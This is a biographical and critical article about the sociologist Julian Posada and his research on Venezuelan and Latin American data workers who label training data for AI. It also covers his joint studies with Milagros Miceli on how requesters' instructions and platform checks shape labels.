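# Julian Posada: career and research on the workers who label data for AI

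## Education, posts and fellowships, from Cali to Yale

Julian Posada, also spelled Julián, is a Colombian-born sociologist and information scientist who studies the people who produce the data used to train artificial intelligence. He received a doctorate from the University of Toronto in 2022 and is an assistant professor of American Studies at Yale University. Most of his research is about Venezuelans who, during their country's economic collapse, earned US dollars at home by labelling images and text for foreign technology companies. His book on them, *Platform Extractivism*, came out in October 2026.

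Posada's ethical argument about AI starts with how the data is made, whereas most such arguments start with a finished system and ask whom it misjudges or whose job it takes. When he became a graduate fellow of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto centre for research on AI and society, he said in the institute's *New cohort of SRI graduate fellows expand research to digital labour* that without dignified working conditions, datasets and the algorithms trained on them "cannot be ethical and reliable". The ethical claim would hold even if badly treated workers produced flawless labels. The claim about reliability is factual and needs evidence, but even a developer with no interest in labour rights would have reason to check it.

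### What data work is

Data work is the human labour of collecting, labelling and checking data for machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For example, a company that wants software to sort faces by gender needs labelled photographs, so it instructs workers to mark each face as "female" or "male". The company then treats these labels as ground truth, meaning the correct answers against which it trains and tests the model. Posada and his frequent co-author Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who was then finishing a computer science doctorate in Berlin, use this example in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif* (2022). They point out that the worker has to guess a stranger's gender and has only two options.

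The company in the example is what researchers call the requester, meaning whoever orders the data and writes the instructions. Requesters can also be universities or other research organisations. They often outsource the labelling, mainly in two ways. They can send the photographs to a labour platform, a website that gives small tasks to people working at home, pays them by the task and classes them as independent contractors. Or they can send the photographs to a business process outsourcing company (BPO), which hires its own staff, usually to work in an office under managers. Posada explains in *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* (2022) that software on the platforms tracks each worker's accuracy and speed, and that the platform can close an account without giving a reason.

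Besides labelling data, workers rate the output of finished systems, such as a search engine's results, and developers use these ratings to refine the systems.

### From Cali to Toronto

Posada grew up in Cali, in south-western Colombia. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), an interview for Tech Policy Press, he told Justin Hendrix that many of his ideas about workers' struggles came from his father, who worked in a factory and belonged to a cooperative. In *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024), Posada lists his multi-racial, working-class upbringing in a country neighbouring Venezuela among the things that shaped his results, along with the Spanish he shared with the people he interviewed. He contrasts this background with the privileges of his post at a private American university, which those people do not have.

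Posada moved to France at 18. On his homepage he lists a *maîtrise* in the humanities from Sorbonne University (2016) and a master's degree in sociology from the School for Advanced Studies in the Social Sciences (2018). He had met gamers and streamers during an internship in the gaming division of a technology company, and his master's thesis, written before he turned to labour, was about a streamer who broadcast the debates of the French National Assembly on Twitch, a site best known for live video of people playing games. Posada wanted to know how the groups of teenagers who watched built political knowledge together.

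Uber Eats and similar delivery apps were just starting up in France at the time. A computer science laboratory at the French National Centre for Scientific Research recruited Posada for a project on how the apps would change restaurant owners' work. He told Hendrix that he decided afterwards to become a researcher.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Posada calls his mentor, was already studying people who do small paid tasks online. The two wrote a chapter together, "The Platformization of Labor and Society", for the second edition of the Oxford University Press collection *Society and the Internet* (2019). Posada returns repeatedly in later papers to the chapter's idea that a platform is both a market and a firm. Like a market, it brings buyers and sellers together, but like a firm, it also sets the rules and supervises the work. The distinction matters because employers have duties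 to their staff that marketplace owners don't have to stallholders, and labour platforms generally present themselves as technology services whose workers are just another group of users.

Posada had planned to keep studying the gig economy. By his account, he changed his plan because of the wave of AI ethics that began around 2018, when universities, companies and international organisations were publishing principles for the responsible use of AI. He told Hendrix he was "very upset" to find that the principles rarely mentioned labour, and that the few mentions concerned the future of work, meaning the jobs that AI might one day change or remove. Yet Casilli, Mary L. Gray and Lilly Irani had been writing about people who were already working for the AI industry, on platforms such as Appen and Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

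In *The Future of Work Is Here* (2020), one of his first publications, Posada argued that ethical frameworks cannot by themselves guarantee workers' rights, because nobody enforces them and they leave some of the people concerned unrepresented. He added that the debate about AI and labour focused on what happens when an employer brings AI into a workplace and overlooked the labour that goes into making AI.

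He made the argument more forcefully a year later in an essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. *Why AI Needs Ethics from Below* applies the most common terms in the published principles to data workers. Posada argued that there can be no "fairness" in AI without fair work, and no "transparency" while platforms silence hundreds of workers. He extended the criticism to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He argued that people who ask how to respect the plurality of human perspectives will not find an answer while they build systems that disregard the workers who label the data.

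The essay is a strong protest, but its argument has a gap because the meaning of "fairness" changes partway through. Computer scientists who write about fair algorithms usually mean that a system treats different groups of people alike, and a system could do that even if underpaid workers had labelled its data. To close the gap, Posada could argue that fairness should cover everyone a system affects, including its makers, but that repeats the moral half of his case. Otherwise he has to show that bad working conditions affect the data, which requires fieldwork.

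### Why Venezuela

Posada pursued the question at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, where Alessandro Delfanti supervised the dissertation. (They have continued to work together, most recently with James Steinhoff on a 2025 article about remotely operated robots.) In an early abstract, *The Ghost Workers of Artificial Intelligence*, Posada proposed to compare workers in Canada and Colombia. Venezuela was not part of the original plan.

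Posada found his dissertation topic at a meeting in Paris of a network of digital labour researchers. He, Delfanti, Casilli and the sociologist Paola Tubaro had won a grant to turn the European network into an international one. At the meeting, Florian Schmidt presented an analysis of web traffic to data work sites. Research led by Mark Graham at Oxford had already shown that online labour in general, including freelance design and programming, is divided between North and South, with countries such as India, the Philippines and Bangladesh well represented among the workers. Schmidt found much the same pattern for data work, but a great deal of the traffic unexpectedly came from Venezuela, and he did not know why. Posada remembers thinking, "This is it." He spoke Spanish and knew of almost no research on Latin American data workers.

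He is less sure of the date. In the interview he first places the talk at the 2018 conference, then in 2019, the year he says he began developing the project. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) cites publications by Schmidt from 2019 and 2022 for the finding that Venezuelans made up nearly 75 percent of the workforce on some data work platforms, so the talk could have taken place in either year.

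Posada then analysed the traffic of several large platforms himself. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The humanity of data*, he found more data workers in Venezuela than in any other country outside the United States. In *Deeply Embedded Wages*, he says more carefully that Venezuela comes second to the United States in web traffic to the sites that workers use. This wording is better because traffic measures visits rather than people. In his interviews, Posada found families who shared one account and individuals who held several, so the number of workers could be well above or below what the traffic suggests. The ranking is therefore rough, but it was enough for choosing where to do fieldwork.

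In 2020, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research on developing countries, gave Posada a doctoral research award. He had funding for fieldwork in Latin America, but the pandemic closed the borders, so he did the whole study online, interviewing 38 workers between February and August 2021.

### One dissertation, several titles

The working titles show how the project's purpose changed. The abstract for *The Ghost Workers of Artificial Intelligence* opened with the statement "Artificial intelligence does not exist", at least not in the sense of machines capable of judgement, but it focused mainly on the family, friends and colleagues who support home workers.

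By the time of the IDRC award, the title was "Embeddedness and social reproduction in human-aided artificial intelligence", which used two terms from social theory for the same interest. Embeddedness is the degree to which institutions and personal ties shape and limit economic activity. Social reproduction is the care, housework and public services that keep people able to work.

In May 2021, Posada's focus moved from who supports data workers to who has power over them. *The Coloniality of Data Work in Latin America* (2021), a two-page paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society, takes its title from coloniality, a concept in Latin American thought that refers to the persistence of colonial hierarchies of labour and knowledge after formal colonial rule has ended. Posada argued that the way platforms organise the work limits what workers can decide when they label data, and that ideologies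 from the Global North, the world's richer countries, make the arrangement look legitimate.

Posada's AI Now essay was published on 23 September 2021 in a series called *New AI lexicon*, with an author note that gave his dissertation yet another title, *Unsustainable Data Work*. The word "unsustainable" comes from his older line of thought. In *Embedded Reproduction*, Posada concludes that platform data work is unsustainable because workers and their communities end up bearing its social and economic risks. He therefore seems to have used both framings for some months in 2021.

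Posada settled on coloniality as the theme of his thesis. His own citation of the finished work, from 2022, gives the title as *The Coloniality of Data Work: Power and Inequality in Data Production for Machine Learning*. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) adds the word "Outsourced" before "Data Production", which can cause a search for the thesis to miss it. The material on families and neighbours had become the *Embedded Reproduction* article.

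### Posts, grants and policy reports

While a doctoral student, Posada was a junior fellow of Massey College, a residential college for graduate students in Toronto. Notes from Below's page *Julian Posada* lists the fellowship without dates, but he gave the college as his address on the manuscript of *Embedded Reproduction*, which he finished no earlier than August 2021, when the last interviews took place. The Schwartz Reisman fellowship ran for one year, 2021–22. He went to the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin as a research fellow from 15 March to 15 June 2022 to work with Miceli. According to the institute's page *Julian Posada*, the plan was to analyse more than 200 instruction documents and around 40 interviews with Latin American data workers.

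Posada next went to Yale as a postdoctoral associate in the Department of American Studies. In the author notes to their 2022 article for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Posada and Miceli state that he would join the department that summer and become an assistant professor in Critical Information Studies the following year. Critical Race Digital Studies' *Julian Posada* also places the postdoctoral post in American Studies and dates the faculty appointment from July 2023. Before he took up the faculty post, he was also a fellow of the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School. The Berggruen Institute's *Julian Posada* lists the fellowship alongside the postdoctoral post, but the two were separate, and the law school did not employ him. He was also a faculty affiliate of Yale's Center for the Study of Race, Indigeneity, and Transnational Migration.

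In 2023 Posada wrote a report, *Platform Authority and Data Quality*, for the Berggruen Institute and Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry. He has since cited it to support the practical part of his argument, that workers' loss of autonomy is linked to a decline in data quality. The Social Science Research Council's *Julian Posada* also mentions a policy report for the provincial government of Ontario but doesn't name it. By May 2025, when he gave a keynote in New York for the research institute Data & Society (2025), he had also held a visiting appointment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

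His largest commitment of these years was the Just Tech Fellowship. The Social Science Research Council's *Announcing the 2024–2026 Just Tech Fellows* (2024) named him on 1 July 2024 as one of ten fellows in the programme's third cohort. Each fellow receives two years of support through an award that is not tied to particular expenses, plus supplementary funding. In return, Posada promised a book, *Platform Extractivism*, under contract with the University of California Press, as well as a policy report and workshops on labour organising with data workers and their organisations. His earlier grants paid him to study how data workers live and work, but the workshops are meant to help those workers change their conditions.

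## The doctoral study of Venezuelan data workers

In the summer of 2020, Posada did his own analysis of web traffic to 93 platforms. He reported in *Disembeddedness in Machine Learning Data Work* (2021) that it showed the same pattern Schmidt had described, including Venezuela's unexpected prominence.

In the 38 interviews that followed, he asked workers about their platform work, their personal networks and their access to public services. Most were Venezuelans living in Venezuela, and two had migrated to Colombia. In November 2022 he went back to four of them, choosing people who knew the digital currency market well.

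The interviewees worked for three platforms, which Posada gave pseudonyms. Tasksource workers classify and outline objects in images for self-driving cars. Workerhub workers label images, text and video for content moderation and online shops. Clickrating workers enter data and check a search engine's results.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a researcher can reach workers by posting a questionnaire as a paid task. Posada could not do this on the three platforms in the study, which accept only certain AI developers as clients. He instead posted a call in eleven open groups on Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp and Reddit where workers talk to one another, and later asked interviewees to introduce colleagues. This is a reasonable way to reach people whom the companies will not identify, but the share of the 38 participants who had a certain problem cannot be taken as the share of all Venezuelan data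 workers who had it.

### Inflation, dollars and free laptops

Oil brought in 99 percent of Venezuela's export earnings, and the economy collapsed after the price fell in 2014. Posada gives an inflation rate of 130,000 percent for 2018 and 2,348 percent for 2021. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, told him that her monthly pension was worth about one US dollar and would not buy half a dozen eggs. Olivia, a petroleum engineering graduate who had tested oil for the same company, lost her job in the pandemic and made platform work her main occupation. Katherine described an exchange rate that moved between nine in the morning and one in the afternoon, so that someone whose pay came in bolívares at breakfast was poorer by lunch. (Posada quotes her rate as about 2,800 bolívares to the dollar, and calls it staggering that another worker, Enrique, reported three million nine days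 later. Katherine was almost certainly counting in thousands, since Melba's dollar was worth 1.8 million.)

Any job that paid in dollars was attractive under these conditions, and data work required only a computer and an internet connection. Many interviewees used Canaima laptops, which the government had given to schoolchildren and teachers and which families kept or sold second-hand. Nobody in the study paid directly for electricity, and the state subsidised internet access, though both failed often. Still, as Posada points out, foreign platforms could not have operated in the country without this infrastructure, and they pay no tax there.

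Torres, in *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, suggests that so many people went online also because Uber and the Latin American delivery company Rappi do not operate in Venezuela. Unemployed people therefore had little chance of the app work that has become common in neighbouring countries.

### From qualifying test to ban

Workerhub lets workers choose their tasks. Most choose by pay, but some have other reasons. Alcides, for example, avoided classifying pornographic images because he had younger siblings at home. Clickrating and Tasksource usually assign the tasks, which can appear at any hour and run out soon afterwards, so workers have to keep watching the screen. Workers must also pass a qualifying exam before starting, and Tasksource adds training with company coaches and further tests. The platforms don't pay for any of this time.

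Once the worker starts, the software mixes in items that the client has already labelled. If the worker's label differs from the client's, the software bans the worker from the task. It may also present an item again and ban a worker who answers differently the second time. Workers receive no reason and cannot appeal. In more severe cases, the platform closes the worker's account, and the worker loses any earnings still in it.

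The checks measure agreement with the client, which is a sensible test of accuracy when the client's label is right. If the label is wrong or debatable, the software penalizes careful workers for disagreeing, and workers who are never told why they were banned can't learn from the ban or point out the client's mistake. This partly supports Posada's claim that working conditions affect the reliability of data, although the interviews cannot show how often this happens.

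Workers could also lose their place for reasons unrelated to their labels. Mario was on a special Tasksource programme that paid by the hour. He had worked 17 hours and then most of another night, but the night's hours did not count. At about ten in the morning he raised this with the moderators, who told him to wait. By seven in the evening they had removed him from the group.

Pay ranged from 30 cents per 1,000 tasks to a few dollars per task. The lowest-paid tasks take a single click, while marking every object in a large image can take an hour. At the lowest rate, a worker who clicked every two seconds without a break would earn about 54 cents an hour. Posada does not report average earnings for the 38, but Eduardo, a Clickrating worker, said that 50 dollars was half a month's income. Enrique, who lived with his wife, mother and aunt, said food alone cost about 50 dollars a week.

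### Embedded reproduction

Posada uses the term "embedded reproduction" to explain how people keep going under these conditions. It combines the two ideas he started from, embeddedness and social reproduction. The economic historian Karl Polanyi introduced the idea of embeddedness, and later researchers split it into two senses. In the normative sense, work is embedded when laws, welfare and customs limit what the market can do to the worker. In the network sense, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter made popular, work is embedded when people rely on personal ties of trust to do business. Posada argues that Venezuelan data work is barely embedded in the normative sense, since workers have no employment rights and the state offers little help, so workers rely heavily on personal networks. Relatives, colleagues and neighbours do the social reproduction by cooking, looking after children,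 nursing the sick and making sure there is water, so that the worker is ready to log in again the next day.

All the interviewees lived with family, and in most cases the platform provided most or all of the household's income. Some families worked together, such as a couple who shared two computers in shifts with three of their children, but more often one person labelled data while relatives, mostly women, ran the house. Wilmar's mother-in-law cooked, bathed the children and looked after them from Monday to Friday. Eduardo bought groceries on his days off and sometimes made lunch, while his wife, mother and aunt did most of the cooking, laundry and cleaning. Olivia had run her father's household because she was the eldest daughter. An aunt then took her in and nursed her through malaria, and Olivia stayed on with her. The aunt did most of the chores.

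Online groups provided help that the platforms did not. The large free groups had up to 12,000 members. On Facebook, workers reposted criticism that Tasksource's moderators had deleted from the official Discord channel, and after the company closed its hourly programme some proposed a strike. Nobody went on strike, which Posada attributes to how much the workers depended on the platform.

Clickrating workers preferred private groups, which rarely had more than a hundred members and charged 3 to 5 dollars a month. For Eduardo, 5 dollars would have been a twentieth of his monthly earnings. New members had to give their identity documents and home address, which the administrators checked on the electoral council's website. In return they got alerts from bots when a task appeared (some tasks lasted only seconds), guides in Spanish to the English instructions, and introductions to reliable currency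 traders. The administrators also dealt with disputes. Eduardo recalled a colleague who had paid 100 dollars for ten Clickrating accounts and received nothing. The group tracked down the seller, who had lost her electricity, and the buyer got the money back.

Posada recruited through online groups, so one would expect his interviewees to use them. He acknowledges this, and adds that the few who belonged to no group relied on a relative who passed on information from a group. His sample would still miss people who tried the work alone and gave up. This problem affects the evidence about housework less, because he did not choose people for their domestic arrangements.

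Neighbours mattered mostly for water and rubbish. Where Lucas lived, residents chose a neighbour to work a shared pump each morning and fill the wells. Angélica, who lived near an oil extraction site, kept her rubbish in the backyard because she did not want to burn it near her son, who had asthma. She could not afford a private collection, which cost 20 dollars.

Posada cites these arrangements as evidence that data work is unsustainable, but this is the least convincing part of the article. Lucas's neighbours would need the pump even if none of them had ever labelled an image, and Posada says that the relationships he describes do not exist only for data work. To find out whether platforms leave a community worse off, he would have had to compare it with a similar one where people did not do data work. The household evidence is better because it connects unpaid work directly to the platform.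 The platform pays one person by the task, and that person can spend all day online only because someone else is doing unpaid work at home.

### Following a wage

In *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024), Posada traces what happens to workers' pay after they earn it. If Tasksource owes a worker 10 dollars, it pays into Airtm, a digital wallet from Mexico, which credits the worker with 10 AirUSD. This currency follows the dollar but exists only inside Airtm, so the worker has to find another user who will exchange it for money in a bank account or a different wallet. Airtm keeps 1.25 percent, or about 12 cents.

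Clickrating and Workerhub pay through PayPal. In June 2021 PayPal charged Venezuelans at least 0.89 percent to transfer money out, and more than 5 percent on a transfer of 100 dollars. To avoid such charges, many workers move their pay to a cheaper wallet such as Binance. Some local traders accept digital dollars but many want bolívares, so workers eventually sell their dollars to a broker, who sends bolívares to an ordinary bank account. The broker takes a cut, and a dishonest one may take everything, so workers pay for introductions. They then have to spend the bolívares before they lose their value.

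Posada doesn't say how much the brokers take, so we can't say how much of the 10 dollars reaches the worker. The fees he does list are small compared with what a salary in bolívares lost to inflation. Workers' dependence on the wallets seems to me a more serious problem, because the wallets also serve as savings accounts. Javier, a Workerhub worker, kept his savings either in Airtm or in dollar notes. A wallet company can change its fees or freeze an account until the owner proves who they are. Andrés had no passport and used an account in his cousin's name. Roberto, who is Black, waited a month for Airtm to match his selfie to his identity card while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada attributes such delays to face recognition that works less well on darker skin. The technology is known to have this fault, but one man's long wait is weak evidence that it caused the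 delays here.

Some workers took more risk in the hope of a return. Eduardo put 50 dollars into cryptocurrencies, mostly Bitcoin. His investment doubled, then lost value in mid-2021 after a series of tweets by Elon Musk.

### The claim of coloniality

In his thesis, Posada interprets data work as a case of coloniality, in which a colonial hierarchy persists after colonial rule has ended. Casilli (2017) had already applied the concept to online labour in *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*. He argued that comparisons with slavery and colonisation miss what is historically new about today's inequalities, and proposed "coloniality" as the better term. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, later applied the work of Aníbal Quijano, a leading theorist of coloniality, to the AI industry as a whole.

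Part of Posada's claim is that "centuries-old global divisions of labor persist", with requesters in rich countries and workers in the Global South. His traffic analysis broadly fits this, except that the United States has more traffic to workers' sites than Venezuela does. The timing is also a problem, because Venezuelans joined the platforms in large numbers after their economy collapsed, and the collapse explains this better than the colonial past does. Posada could reply that an economy that depends on exporting one raw material is itself a colonial inheritance. That may be right, but it is an argument about Venezuelan history that interviews with data workers can't settle.

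Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), in *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*, compared data work in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France. They found that Malagasy workers label data for companies in France, the former colonial ruler, while Venezuelans work mainly for clients in the United States rather than Spain. The researchers call the Venezuelan pattern a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century policy by which the United States claimed the Americas as its sphere of influence. They conclude that colonial history matters but that the AI industry does not simply repeat it.

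Posada also argues that platforms compel workers to reproduce the requesters' categories even when these clash with the workers' own view of the world, and he sees this as continuing the suppression of indigenous knowledge. The argument rests largely on the task instructions, which he analysed with Miceli. His best evidence from the interviews is the hidden checks, because workers keep a task only if they give the client's answer. Neither of his two articles on the interviews, however, describes a case in which a platform overrode indigenous knowledge. The argument is stronger for tasks like content moderation, where people can reasonably disagree, than for marking where a car ends and the road begins, which doesn't require workers to give up a worldview.

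### Other evidence on Venezuelan workers

Tubaro, Casilli and their colleagues studied Venezuelan data workers at about the same time. They are hardly strangers to Posada, since Casilli was his mentor and Tubaro shared a grant with him, but they collected their own data and recruited differently. For *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, they posted a questionnaire as a paid task on the platforms Microworkers and Clickworker, so they could reach people who belonged to no online group. They received 214 answers from Venezuela and interviewed 22 workers there. (Their other papers on Venezuela draw on the same round of surveys, so agreement among them should not count as several separate confirmations.)

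They agree with Posada on the main points. Data work was the main source of income for 75 percent of the Venezuelans, compared with 31 percent of the Argentines and 34 percent of the Brazilians. About 68 percent spent the money on necessities. Only 36 percent were women, and the researchers suggest that women with care duties have less time to compete for tasks. Venezuelans were also more likely than any other nationality in the sample to be in touch with other data workers and join online groups. Torres, a member of the same team, reports that 41 percent of the Venezuelans had heard about the work from someone they knew, compared with 18 percent across Latin America. Posada's finding about networks therefore probably does not just reflect where he looked for interviewees.

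Casilli and colleagues are more positive about pay, writing that platforms provide "higher and more stable income flows than local jobs". The Venezuelans in the survey earned an average of 70 dollars a month from data work. That was several times the minimum wage, which was below 20 dollars in 2021, but only about half the average Venezuelan wage of 138 dollars that the team cites. The figures come from slightly different years, and not everyone in the survey worked full time. Even so, data work seems to have paid well compared with a pension or a minimum-wage job, but not clearly well compared with other work.

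The team also portrays workers as more active. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) report in *Where does AI come from?* that when one platform limited Venezuelans to 10 percent of the tasks in international projects, some wrote scripts to get around the quota. Others used virtual private networks to appear to be in another country, at the risk of losing their accounts. In *Uninvited Protagonists*, Torres Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) sort such practices into resilience (coping), reworking (bending the conditions in one's favour) and resistance (open opposition), and find less resistance than the other two. Posada also describes bots, guides and shared accounts, and calls the support of families and groups a form of resistance. But he mostly presents these networks as a burden that platforms shift onto other people, while Torres Cierpe and Tubaro see them as the means by which workers act, and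 the same Telegram group can be both. Neither account offers much hope of collective bargaining. Posada found talk of a strike that never happened, and Torres found that members of the group she studied did not discuss their working conditions at all.

The platform justified the quota partly by complaining of "unsatisfactory" Venezuelan work. Tubaro and colleagues think power cuts, slow connections and old computers were the more likely cause of any poor quality. If so, bad conditions harm the data, as Posada says, but better equipment might help as much as more autonomy would. Neither Posada nor Tubaro's team tested this by comparing labels from workers in good and bad conditions.

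Payment records from the platform Remotasks come closer to a test, although the study that used them is not independent, since Posada is its first author. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, examines a scheme that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the American company Scale AI, ran in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021. The scheme offered training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. The company supplied the hours, quality scores, bonuses and payments of every participant, so the researchers did not have to rely on volunteers recruited through Facebook. They found that the workforce grew steadily through 2020 and that many people made the scheme their main source of income, although a few people did most of the work. The records also support complaints like Mario's. The company capped paid hours, and the researchers found its criteria for bonuses, sanctions and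 added hours unclear. Participation fell in 2021, partly because conditions had worsened, and Remotasks then shut the scheme down.

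## Joint research with Milagros Miceli and others on who decides what data mean

The Venezuelan interviews showed that workers keep a task only if they give the answer the client wants. The interviews could not show how clients decide on those answers, because platform workers have no contact with clients. Posada studied that question with Milagros Miceli, who had done fieldwork inside a company whose managers help its largest client write the instructions.

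### Miceli and the company in Buenos Aires

In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data workers* (2024), Miceli recalls joining the Berlin institute six years earlier, in a research group that had previously included only computer scientists. She now leads the institute's group on data, algorithmic systems and ethics. According to the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Milagros Miceli*, she is also a research lead there and a lecturer at the Technical University of Berlin. She runs the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers act as researchers in their own communities.

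In May and June 2019, Miceli did fieldwork at a BPO in Buenos Aires that she and Posada call Alamo. She shadowed workers and sat in on briefings and client meetings, after signing an agreement not to identify the clients. Alamo had about 400 data workers and recruited them from poor neighbourhoods, a practice that the industry calls impact sourcing. One project manager said that if a candidate seemed able to find a job elsewhere, the company preferred to hire someone else. Unlike the Venezuelans, Alamo's workers had a regular salary and benefits, which they had won by organising. But the salary was the legal minimum and left them below the poverty line. (Three joint papers convert it to 1.50, 1.70 and 1.80 US dollars an hour.)

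Miceli had already written about power in image labelling in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). Posada contributed research on the three Venezuelan platforms. The comparison is useful because software manages the platform workers, while people manage Alamo's workers. If both groups defer to the client, automated management can't be the only reason.

### From instruction to label

Miceli and Posada combined their fieldwork in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), the research paper behind the Schwartz Reisman Institute article of the same name. They analysed 210 instruction documents, their own observations, including from doing some of the tasks, and 55 interviews with data workers, six managers and eight requesters. The preprint's text gives 41 interviews with workers, but its table adds up to 43, probably because the table includes twice the two people who worked for both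 Tasksource and Workerhub. Some of the Venezuelans interviewed, such as Olivia, also appear in Posada's doctoral research, so the paper is not an independent check on his findings there.

The title uses Michel Foucault's term for a network of texts, practices and objects through which power works, often so smoothly that people take it for granted. A prison, a standard example, depends on laws and files, on what guards and prisoners do every day, and on walls and locks. Miceli and Posada likewise studied the instructions for data work, what people do with them, and what the tools allow.

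One set of instructions asked workers to sort faces by race for facial recognition. The options were White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. Workers had to choose one, and could use "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race. Many of the Latin American workers said the list made no sense to them. A Venezuelan may know white, Black and Indigenous people who are all Latin American, but the software does not let workers add an option. If the platform already holds the client's answer for a face, a different choice lowers the worker's accuracy score. The dataset then records the worker's choice as the person's race, and a developer who uses it later does not see the worker's doubts or the reasons for the list.

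Miceli and Posada think the requester took the categories from US anti-discrimination law to reduce its legal risk. They infer this from the wording, and the requester may just have used categories its staff already knew. Either way, the requester supplied the list and the workers could not change it.

Requesters also decided what counted as hateful in content moderation tasks. Gonzalo, who worked for Workerhub, said that a requester would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latin American reader would. In another task, a meme that showed figures in kippahs inside an oven did not count as racist under the requester's rules.

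At Alamo, managers hold "criteria alignment" meetings before a project starts so that everyone interprets the data the same way. Most workers there said that they follow the client when in doubt, because the client knows what the system is for. On one project, the client let them invent their own labels for vehicles in road footage, as long as they used "neutral" Spanish. The workers and managers then argued about which words the client would consider neutral. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because they tried to guess what the client wanted even without a list of labels to follow.

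The tools leave even less room for judgement. Workers usually choose from a fixed menu, and on Tasksource and Workerhub an accuracy score stays at the top of the screen. Besides the checks Posada had described before, the platforms seem to compare workers' answers and treat the most common one as correct. Miceli and Posada infer this from interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk. Workers respond by sharing guides that help them answer as the majority does. A requester who sees high agreement may therefore think that many people reached the same judgement independently when they had read the same guide.

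The paper shows convincingly that workers defer to requesters, but it doesn't measure whether the labels are worse as a result. Its closest evidence is the testimony of the requesters, who agreed that BPOs cost more than platforms and deliver better data. Miceli and Posada take this as a reason to improve working conditions. But the requesters attributed the better data to BPOs' stable teams and to managers who can pass questions to the client, and a company could copy both without raising anyone's pay.

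### Bias or power

Many computer scientists have studied the people who label data as a source of error. They have found, for example, that workers with extreme opinions label opinionated text differently, and have designed methods to correct for this. In the commentary *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021; final version 2022) argue that these researchers are asking the wrong question. "Studying up" is the anthropologist Laura Nader's phrase for research on people with power, whom anthropologists had tended to neglect.

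Miceli and colleagues begin with Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015, Facebook's software cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America because it classified their names as fake, for instance because they consisted of several words. A researcher looking for bias would say that the training data contained too few Indigenous names and would add more. Miceli and colleagues accept this diagnosis but object that it leaves out who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

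They apply the same reasoning to data workers. They reject three assumptions they find in research on worker bias: that every item has one true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that the data gets worse when they do. They argue that the supposed true label is often the requester's choice, that workers who can lose their income for a wrong answer have little freedom to express their own views, and that a worker who disagrees may have noticed a fault in the instructions. They therefore want researchers to also study what requesters need, what pressures requesters are under, and how their demands affect the workers.

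The point about freedom is the strongest, and the fieldwork supports it, but it doesn't hold for every task. Gonzalo also said the examples in the hate speech instructions were too basic to settle real cases, so the worker has to interpret the context and decide. Two workers under the same threat of a ban could give different answers because they hold different opinions. Requesters decide which answers are available and which are punished, but workers' own views still matter where the instructions are vague. Studies of worker bias can measure that remaining variation, and are misleading only if the researcher treats the requester's answer as neutral.

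The commentary also claims that data is "always biased", because nobody can label it from a neutral standpoint. Even if this is true, some datasets are worse than others. Anyone who wants "better and more just data", as Posada and his co-authors do, needs a way to tell which ones are worse, but the commentary offers questions about power rather than a standard. The lack of a standard matters less for their practical advice, which is to combine the two kinds of research and to record how people made a dataset as well as what it contains.

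### Designing documents with workers

In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Posada and five co-authors tried to put that advice into practice. Machine learning researchers use standard forms, such as Datasheets for Datasets, to describe a finished dataset. Miceli and her colleagues wanted documents that would record the work as it happened and be useful to the people doing it. Over two and a half years, they conducted 33 interviews and five design workshops with Alamo and with Action Data, a Bulgarian company that paid freelancers by the piece.

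In 2019, Alamo's documents mostly recorded workers' errors, and a scoreboard showed everyone's performance to the whole company. The researchers pointed out that this conflicted with Alamo's stated aim of helping its workers develop. One of the founders agreed, and the company built a wiki for each project that explained its purpose, tools and best practices. Clients began to read the wikis, correct them and ask for additions. Team leaders complained of the extra work, and one, Sole, asked, "who am I doing this for?"

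The researchers proposed workshops to refocus the wikis on the workers' needs. Alamo took months to agree. It repeatedly declined to invite a client, and it turned down a session without managers, citing scheduling. Thirteen workers and four managers met online in October 2021. Some of the workers had not known they were allowed to read other projects' wikis. Workers asked for access to the full versions, and managers replied that clients wanted the information kept confidential. The workers suggested keeping everything in one place, showing the history of edits, explaining technical terms, and using more pictures and videos in task instructions.

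Action Data first employed refugees in Bulgaria, but by November 2021 workers in Syria were doing 90 percent of its projects through a partner organisation. After the researchers' first report, the company started a machine learning course for its workers and built a database of its projects that only managers and the clients concerned could see. Its managers later drafted forms that set out what each side had agreed, partly to stop clients from adding demands halfway through. Thirteen of the Syrian workers discussed the forms in the workshops. One workshop included a client, a team at a Nordic university that needed thermal video labelled to detect people falling into a harbour. The last session was for the Syrian workers alone.

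Workers at both companies wanted to know about the task, the team and the pay, and they wanted requesters to receive their feedback. Miceli and colleagues propose treating a project document as a "boundary object", something that different groups use for their own purposes while its core stays the same. A botanist and a tourist, for example, look for different things on a city map, but the streets are the same for both. A worker could use a project document to understand a difficult case, and a requester could use it to see how workers had resolved that case.

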